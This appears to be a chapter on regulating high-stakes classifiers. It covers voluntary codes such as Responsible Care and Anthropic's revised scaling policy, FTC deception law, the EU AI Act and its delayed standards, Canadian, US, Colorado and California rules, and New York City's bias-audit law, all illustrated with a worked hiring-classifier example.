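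Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as the theory of failure predicts. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more reputation to lose. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore concluded that they had no evidence that the programme helped, but they were cautious about claiming that it did harm.

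Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in this period, so many members could have truthfully advertised large reductions that the programme did not cause. More recently, the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has reported that Responsible Care companies have cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Judging whether the programme caused that cut would also require a comparison with companies outside it.

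### Later studies of Responsible Care

Later findings partly differ from King and Lenox's, depending on which promise is examined. Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. In an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that firms might have joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution and wanted help. If so, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. King and Lenox dealt with this problem in their second analysis but relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study.

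*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compares plants inside and outside a self-regulation programme, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining from differences between firms that join and firms that don't, the researchers used factors that should affect a firm's decision to join but not pollution at the plant being studied. For example, strict rules at a firm's New Jersey plant might make membership more attractive without directly changing emissions at its Louisiana plant. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

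The same two economists found that the programme made plants safer. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

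These findings are compatible. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and make the national news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Companies may keep the promises that save them money and neglect the rest, though neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, a vendor of hiring software will fix errors that annoy employers faster than errors that harm only rejected applicants.

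King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The industry's own institute inspected power plants and twice gave its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet." The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition between them, so the threat of a penalty may not explain all of the difference.

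### When a company withdraws its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy dealt with dangers such as help in making biological weapons, not with discrimination. Version 3.0 removed that commitment, which many people had understood to mean that Anthropic would pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

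Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. The old policy used capability thresholds to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards, but tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had acted more slowly than the company hoped, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to a summary on Slashdot. The new policy also includes Anthropic's argument that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead.

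Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A hiring vendor that promised to withdraw any product with an impact ratio below 0.8 would have a similar incentive to choose test data that kept the ratio from falling below that level.

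Anthropic kept its safeguards and now presents many of the stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals. It describes the goals as public targets "rather than being hard commitments." According to the Slashdot summary, the company would still delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and believed catastrophic risks were significant.

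The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. They argue that if the problem is that companies can't act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

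The old promise was weaker than it appeared, because a footnote in the second version of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the impression that the commitment was firm. But they came to view the update more favourably, because they think it's better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise that nobody will honour.

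That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also supports much of the case against voluntary codes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast." A commitment like this is useful only if the company keeps it when tempted to break it, and competition was a foreseeable temptation. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. The company could put those safeguards in place without its competitors' cooperation, but it withdrew the part of the promise that might have required it to stop development.

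### When a broken promise is deceptive

A company that signs a voluntary code can get into legal trouble for misleading people about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and matters to their decisions, such as whether to buy a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

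The wording of a promise therefore matters a great deal. If a vendor advertises that it tests every release for bias and it doesn't, the statement is false. A promise to test future releases is harder to challenge, because the vendor may have meant it and later changed its mind. Leaving the promise on its website after that would be risky, though. A vague statement such as "We aim to be fair" commits the vendor to almost nothing.

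In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no gender or racial bias. IntelliVision settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable tests. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. Facebook accepted an order after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

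The FTC is now investigating AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic one day after the White House accord, though the agency had begun it that summer. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

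Investigators could use a company's marketing materials and records of safeguards to compare what it told customers with what it did. But the FTC has not accused either company of deception in this inquiry, and it can also examine practices that are unfair but not deceptive. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

Deception law has two weaknesses as a way to enforce voluntary codes. It mainly helps people who relied on the promise, such as an employer that bought a hiring tool because of the vendor's claims, and does less for an applicant the tool rejected. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A vendor that never mentions bias testing can't be caught lying about it, and a cautious lawyer will prefer a non-binding goal to a firm commitment.

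### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has reduced this problem by attaching a voluntary code to legal duties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on them either way, including on Meta, which declined to sign the same month. A company that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show the European Commission that it has met its duties by other adequate means.

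When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it mainly risked its reputation, but a company that leaves the EU code keeps all its duties under the Act and loses the simplest way to show that it meets them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new risk reports contain broadly the same information as the safety reports expected under the code, so the company could not avoid much of this reporting in Europe by rewriting its own policy.

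The code keeps some advantages of self-regulation, since experts can revise it without amending the Act and a company with a better method doesn't have to follow it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too soon to tell whether companies keep the code's promises better than the ones they made to the White House.

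The code would do little for applicants in the hiring example. It covers developers of general-purpose language models, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. An employer that uses a language model to reject applicants comes under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

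## What would a classifier have to satisfy before it is put into use?

Promises and checklists mostly leave a company free to launch a classifier first and deal with its faults later. Some researchers and lawyers would instead require developers to prove certain things about a high-stakes system before anyone uses it, and several governments have adopted such rules. The proposals and rules differ on what a developer must prove and who should judge the proof.

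### Ten requirements for criminal justice tools

The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in 2019, sets ten requirements for tools like COMPAS. The Partnership is a non-profit with more than 80 members, including technology companies, universities and civil society groups. It took up the subject after California passed a law that would have made courts use risk tools when deciding whom to detain before trial.

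Three of the requirements concern the predictions. The training data must measure what the tool claims to predict. Arrest records are a poor measure of who commits crimes. Black Americans, for example, are much more likely than white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although they use it at similar rates. Developers must also measure and reduce bias, because leaving race out of a model does not prevent it. And a tool must not merge different risks into one score. Missing a court date because the bus didn't come does not make someone dangerous, but a judge who sees only a combined score cannot tell this person from someone likely to commit a crime.

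Three more requirements concern the people who use the scores. They must be able to interpret a prediction and see how uncertain it is, and they must be trained in the tool's limits. In one study of a pretrial tool, only 35% of defendants at the highest risk level missed court or were rearrested, but a judge might assume that the top level of a five-point scale means a risk of 80% to 100%. A prediction of 60% is also much less informative if the plausible range is 30% to 90% than if it is 55% to 65%. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires a written warning with COMPAS scores, but the Partnership expects judges to stop noticing a warning that they see on every report.

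The last four requirements deal with public control. Elected officials, not developers, should make the policy choices, such as where to set the threshold for "high risk". Outside researchers must be able to examine the model and its data, so neither can be a trade secret. Defendants need records that let them challenge a score, and courts must publish regular independent audits.

The Partnership believed that no existing tool met all ten requirements. Nearly all the experts it consulted agreed that courts should not use the tools to detain anyone without an individual hearing, though it might be reasonable to use them to release more people automatically. They disagreed about whether a better tool could ever justify detention without a hearing.

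One objection is that judges have no record of undetected crime either, so if a flawed score predicts better than they do, refusing to use it may leave defendants worse off. The Partnership accepts that some buyers will compare a tool with current practice, but prefers to compare it with other possible reforms. That test is harder to pass and probably better, since giving defendants a lift to court, for example, may prevent more missed hearings than predicting who will miss them.

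The requirements are also not binding, so an organisation can endorse them without giving anything up. Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the principles but defended validated risk assessments, which the organisation had helped to develop and introduce. Many of the Partnership's members worried that governments would set easy standards and keep using the tools.

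### A ban on unnecessary black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Developers would therefore have to look for a simpler model first. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A weaker version of the rule would allow the black box but make the company report how accurate interpretable methods were, which would at least force it to try some.

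Rudin's main example is a replacement for COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS searched the Broward County data for the best short list of rules and found one with three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A short list also leaves less room for typing errors. If staff enter 130 answers for each defendant and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

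Companies often keep the black box and add a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't always match the original, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. It may also rely on different facts than the model does. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an explanation could attribute a defendant's score to race even though the model never used it. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model containing race to the COMPAS scores. Her criticism does not affect ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates, because that comparison doesn't require explaining the formula.

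Unlike Rudin, the Partnership on AI would accept a separate explanation of a complex model. It wants judges to understand predictions, but it doesn't want to force courts to use a less accurate model.

The loss in accuracy from using a simple model varies. Rudin had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, and reported that algorithms usually perform about equally well on data with meaningful, well-organised variables. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a small loss in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box scored 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900. A simple predictor built from explanations of the black box scored 0.895, so the explanations were almost as useful for prediction as the interpretable model. Rudin's rule would need to specify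 whether 0.900 counts as equal to 0.917.

The accuracy lost by using a simple model may also be concentrated in difficult cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested simple rules for allocating donated kidneys on 21,574 past cases. The rules did essentially as well as a black box in the cases they could settle with most certainty, and most of their extra errors came from the less certain ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin.

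A small loss of accuracy does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that people may make better use of a model they understand, particularly when the developer updates it and they need to know what has changed. Only a test with real users can show whether this makes up for the lost accuracy.

Rudin acknowledges drawbacks to her proposal. Companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a free list of rules did the same job, and an overly broad mandate could discourage useful work. Interpretable models also take more effort to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that the methods designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

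Her rule would not guarantee fairness either. An interpretable version of the hiring classifier could still have an impact ratio of 0.70. But an applicant's lawyer could see that it gave a large weight to, say, unbroken employment, and ask the employer to justify that.

### An approval agency for algorithms

Rudin doesn't specify who would check that no simpler model exists. The lawyer Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a regulator that could do this kind of checking. It would be modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug can be sold in the United States. The agency would not regulate most algorithms. It would set standards for some and require disclosure about others, and developers of the most complex and dangerous algorithms would need its approval before selling them. It could also approve a system for one use only and penalise anyone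 who sold it for another.

Tutt gives three reasons for a single national agency: buyers cannot easily judge a complex algorithm, harm is hard to trace to a particular person's mistake, and some failures could be very serious. Lawsuits come after the damage and may be too slow. He uses the history of drug regulation to argue against waiting. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid that it had never tested for toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs before sale.

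He also suggests a possible standard for hiring software. There should be 95% confidence that the applicants it favours do not under-represent any protected group by more than 20%. He took the 20% limit from the four-fifths rule, but requiring 95% confidence makes the standard much stricter. In the hiring example, 160 successful applicants from group B would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the employer would need about 180, an observed ratio of 0.90, to be 95% confident that the true ratio was at least 0.8.

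This standard shows a danger of making a rule of thumb a condition for sale. In the hiring example, the agency would have to reject even a perfect classifier, because its ratio would be 0.75. A small employer with 30 applicants would have too little data to show that even a fair tool meets the standard.

Drugs are also an imperfect comparison. A hiring classifier's results depend on who applies and how recruiters use the score, so a developer's test may reveal little about its effect at a particular company. The Partnership on AI similarly says that risk tools may work in one jurisdiction and fail in another. An agency would therefore have to monitor systems after approval, especially if developers kept retraining them.

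The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that this style of oversight could lead to "check-box certification", distract from enforcing existing laws and let industry capture the regulator. Tutt acknowledges the risk of capture but thinks dividing the work among many agencies or 50 states would more likely lead to inaction.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a self-assessment, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The directive does not bind private employers.

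To use the hiring classifier, a federal department's staff would first complete a questionnaire with roughly 65 questions about risk and 40 about safeguards. The risk questions cover topics such as the kind of decision, the people it affects, the source of the data and how easily someone could reverse the result. The safeguard questions cover topics such as whom the department consulted and how it will check data quality.

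Each answer earns points, and the total for risk becomes a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the assessment reduces the risk score by 15%. The result determines the impact level.

| Level | Score | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The system may make it | No special approval |
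| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may make it | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person must make it | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

Duties to explain decisions and inform the public also increase with the level. At every level, the department must test its data for unintended bias, monitor the results, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish the completed assessment.

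The scheme usefully demands less of a tool for routine paperwork than of one that could deprive someone of a job. But the reduction for safeguards can move a system to a lower level if its raw score is near a boundary. A raw score of 54% puts the hiring classifier at level III. Good marks for safeguards lower the score to about 46%, which is level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The department also answers the questions itself. Outsiders can dispute the published answers, but the directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio that they could use to show that the department should not have launched the system.

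### Minimum practices in the US government

American federal agencies follow a simpler scheme, with only one category of serious risk. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A classifier that screens applicants for a federal job would fit the definition if a low score were the main reason for rejecting them.

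Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions that resemble real use and prepare an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, and its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone who did not develop the system must review it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, give people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

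The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that had a separate requirement to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The assessment still includes testing for civil rights problems, but less prominently.

Agencies had 180 days to publish plans for complying, and until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not follow these practices, a stronger consequence than most voluntary codes provide. The published plans describe procedures and name the officials responsible, so they are poor evidence of whether any particular system passed its tests.

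An agency can also avoid the duty to stop in several ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical work, although the agency has to report the waiver and publish a summary. The agency itself also decides whether a score is a "principal basis" for a decision. If recruiters read a few lines of each CV after seeing the score, the agency could argue that the score was only one consideration.

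### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act goes further than the Canadian and American rules because it applies to private companies. It lists uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 set out what the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must do before selling such a system, and all seven would apply to the hiring classifier.

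| Article | What the developer must do | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Choose a fairness measure and an acceptable limit before seeing the results |
| 10. Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and look for bias | Check whether managers' past ratings underrate group B |
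| 11. Documentation | Describe the design, data and tests before sale | Record why "suited" means a good rating and why the threshold is 0.6 |
| 12. Record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically | Keep enough information to trace what happened to an application |
| 13. Instructions | Give deployers the system's accuracy and limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | Disclose true positive rates of 80% and 70% |
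| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand the output, question it and override it | Allow a recruiter to advance someone who scored 0.55 |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve appropriate levels and guard against feedback loops | Prevent the model from learning its own mistakes when the developer retrains it |

Article 9 requires the developer to define its measures before testing, which addresses the habit of running every metric and reporting the flattering ones. But the developer also chooses the limit, because no article sets a minimum impact ratio or true positive rate. A company could decide that 0.70 was acceptable, document its reasons and sell the product. Unlike someone who completes a voluntary checklist, it would have to defend that decision if a regulator asked. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a system, and the maximum fine for breaking these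 duties is the same as for providers of general-purpose models.

The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the classifier and tell applicants that it is using one. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the classifier's role in the decision.

European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which developers and employers need for bias tests. The original Act gave developers of high-risk systems a limited exception. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems where the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer can therefore check its own results even if the vendor tested the tool on different applicants.

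### Which developers may assess themselves

A developer must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. For most systems on the high-risk list, including those for hiring, education and credit, the developer does this itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

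The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which the developer can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must use an outside body. AI in a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, generally goes through that product's assessment, which often involves an outside body.

Some developers can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that their system performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise has little influence on a decision. This exemption isn't available to systems that profile people, so the hiring classifier could not use it. The Commission proposed that developers who use the exemption no longer have to register their systems. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Parliament and the member states kept the registration requirement and only simplified it.

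Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than review by Tutt's approval agency, and a developer knows its system best. But the developer also has the most to lose from a bad result, and the Act gives it wide discretion to decide what is "appropriate" or "sufficiently representative". Technical standards were supposed to define those terms more precisely.

### The missing standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Developers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has reviewed the text and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. They may use another method, but then they have to persuade a regulator that it is good enough.

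European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards organisations missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and the EU adopted the delay in July 2026, less than a month before the duties would have started.

The European Union said in the adopted text that it was extending the deadlines because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which had made compliance more of a burden than expected. Stand-alone systems such as hiring software now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

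There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a small vendor that guessed what "appropriate" accuracy meant might have to rebuild its product when the standards appeared. But the duties never legally depended on the standards, and applicants have to wait for protection because other people missed their deadlines. The delay could also leave more systems exempt, since a model already on the market when the duties begin usually doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Cooley presents that as a new deadline, but it was already in the original Act.

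CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up their work by skipping the final vote on certain standards if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would be held for the next version of a standard, so an objection might not change the first version that developers use.

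One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It is a management-system standard covering a duty under Article 17, so it does not specify how accurate a classifier must be or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

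The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), both went out for consultation in May. The catalogue entry for the logging draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The quality management standard took about three months to take legal effect after adoption. At that pace, the logging standard would take legal effect about three months before developers' duties begin, and any further delay to the standard could revive the argument for postponing those duties.

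The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards' development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters because a committee that defined an acceptable error rate for hiring software would be deciding a question of applicants' rights as well as engineering.

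### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

Among American states, Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its AI Act of May 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. A company that completed the steps the law set out would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

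The law's supporters wanted to prevent discrimination because a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence to prove it afterwards. The law would have required an employer that knew its classifier had an impact ratio of 0.70 to investigate and take reasonable action.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but objected from the start that it created a "complex compliance regime" and regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The second objection resembles the Office of Legal Counsel's later argument against the Uniform Guidelines. Technology companies also lobbied against the act, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

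Then xAI, which develops the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the law. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the case continued. On 14 May 2026, before any of the law's duties took effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed both houses by large majorities.

Colorado's new statute drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on employment, credit or health care. Someone who gets a bad result must receive an explanation within 30 days. They can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially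 reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply defer to the system.

Colorado's new law requires developers to tell deployers about a system's training data, known limitations and harmful uses. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Colorado's ban on discrimination still applies. In a discrimination case, the new law divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself.

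In the hiring example, the new rights would let an applicant whom the classifier rejected because of a wrong employment date have it corrected and get another chance. But 960 of the 1,500 applicants would be rejected, and each would learn only about their own case. None would see that the selection rates were 40% and 28%, and the law no longer requires the employer to calculate them. The law also gives applicants no right to have a score corrected if the data behind it was accurate.

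The attorney general must adopt rules on the content and format of explanations by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, so companies may have little time to adapt. The court's order in the xAI case also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI had until 11 June to ask for an injunction against the new law, and the attorney general could not enforce that law while such a request was pending.

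### California's rules for the same date

Companies that use automated systems for significant decisions in California must also meet new duties by 1 January 2027 under regulations that the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025. The regulations cover only businesses that are large enough, or handle enough personal data, to fall under California's consumer privacy law.

Like Colorado's rules, California's require notice beforehand and information about how the system reached its result. Unlike Colorado's, they also give people a right to opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the tool only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this second exception needs evidence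 that its classifier meets these conditions, and a ratio of 0.70 would make it harder to show that the classifier does not unlawfully discriminate.

California has also kept a requirement, dropped by Colorado, that businesses assess the privacy risks of these systems and weigh them against the benefits. For systems already in use, businesses have until the end of 2027 to do so. The assessment isn't a test for discrimination, but it makes businesses examine the whole system and not just one complaint.

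Colorado's law covers more systems than California's rules. It applies if a score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. California's rules apply only if the technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to disagree, the employer falls outside California's rules but probably still has to comply with Colorado's. It is much harder for a regulator to check whether the recruiter ever disagrees than whether they have the authority to.

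## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

Employers in Colorado and California have until January 2027 to comply with the new rules there, but New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since 2023. In late 2021, the City Council passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial systems. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, delayed the start twice, and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

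### What the law requires

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Few if any vendors sell a tool that makes hiring decisions entirely alone, so the law's reach depends almost entirely on the meaning of "substantially assist". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

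The law covers an employer that gives a classifier's score 40% of the weight in a decision and gives a written test and references 30% each. It would not apply if the employer gave all three equal weight, even with the same classifier.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The city code, as published by American Legal Publishing, lets candidates ask in writing what data the tool uses, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer has 30 days to answer. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. Candidates cannot sue under the law.

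Applicants can request another selection process, which DLA Piper describes as a right to opt out, but an employer need not offer a human alternative unless another law requires it, for example as an accommodation for a disability. Most other applicants who object to the tool can only decide not to apply.

### What the audit measures

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. Suppose groups A and B in the hiring example are ethnic groups, each with equal numbers of men and women.

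| Category | Applicants | Advance | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 750 | 295 | 39.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 750 | 245 | 32.7% | 0.83 |
| Group A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.70 |
| Men in group A | 500 | 210 | 42% | 1.00 |
| Women in group A | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.90 |
| Men in group B | 250 | 85 | 34% | 0.81 |
| Women in group B | 250 | 55 | 22% | 0.52 |

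The classifier meets the four-fifths rule for women as a whole, but women in group B advance at barely half the rate of men in group A. An audit that treated sex and ethnicity separately would miss this gap, so one of the law's strengths is that it requires audits to combine them.

A ratio of 0.52 does not breach Local Law 144, which sets no minimum. An employer that publishes this table can keep using the classifier unchanged. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the table as evidence in a lawsuit.

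The calculation is different for tools that score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 530 people in group A and 220 in group B scored above it, the rates would be 53% and 44%, and the ratio would be 0.83. But this employer interviews only people who score at least 0.6, and at that threshold the ratio is still 0.70. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the required metrics for not representing how employers use the tools.

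The table also leaves out accuracy. It doesn't show that the classifier wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants in group B and 20% in group A, or whether a high score predicts good work. An employer that chose interviewees by lottery would probably have ratios close to 1.00. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, raised this problem in NYU Tandon's *New York has new rules on AI hiring tools*. She warned that weak audits could lead to "fairwashing", in which useless hiring software gets a stamp of approval.

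Age, disability and religion do not appear in the table either. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example means fewer than 30 people. Ratios for such small groups are unreliable, but omitting them leaves the people in those groups with no information about how the tool treats them.

### Looking for audits on 391 websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. The employers were a random sample from a list mainly of organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

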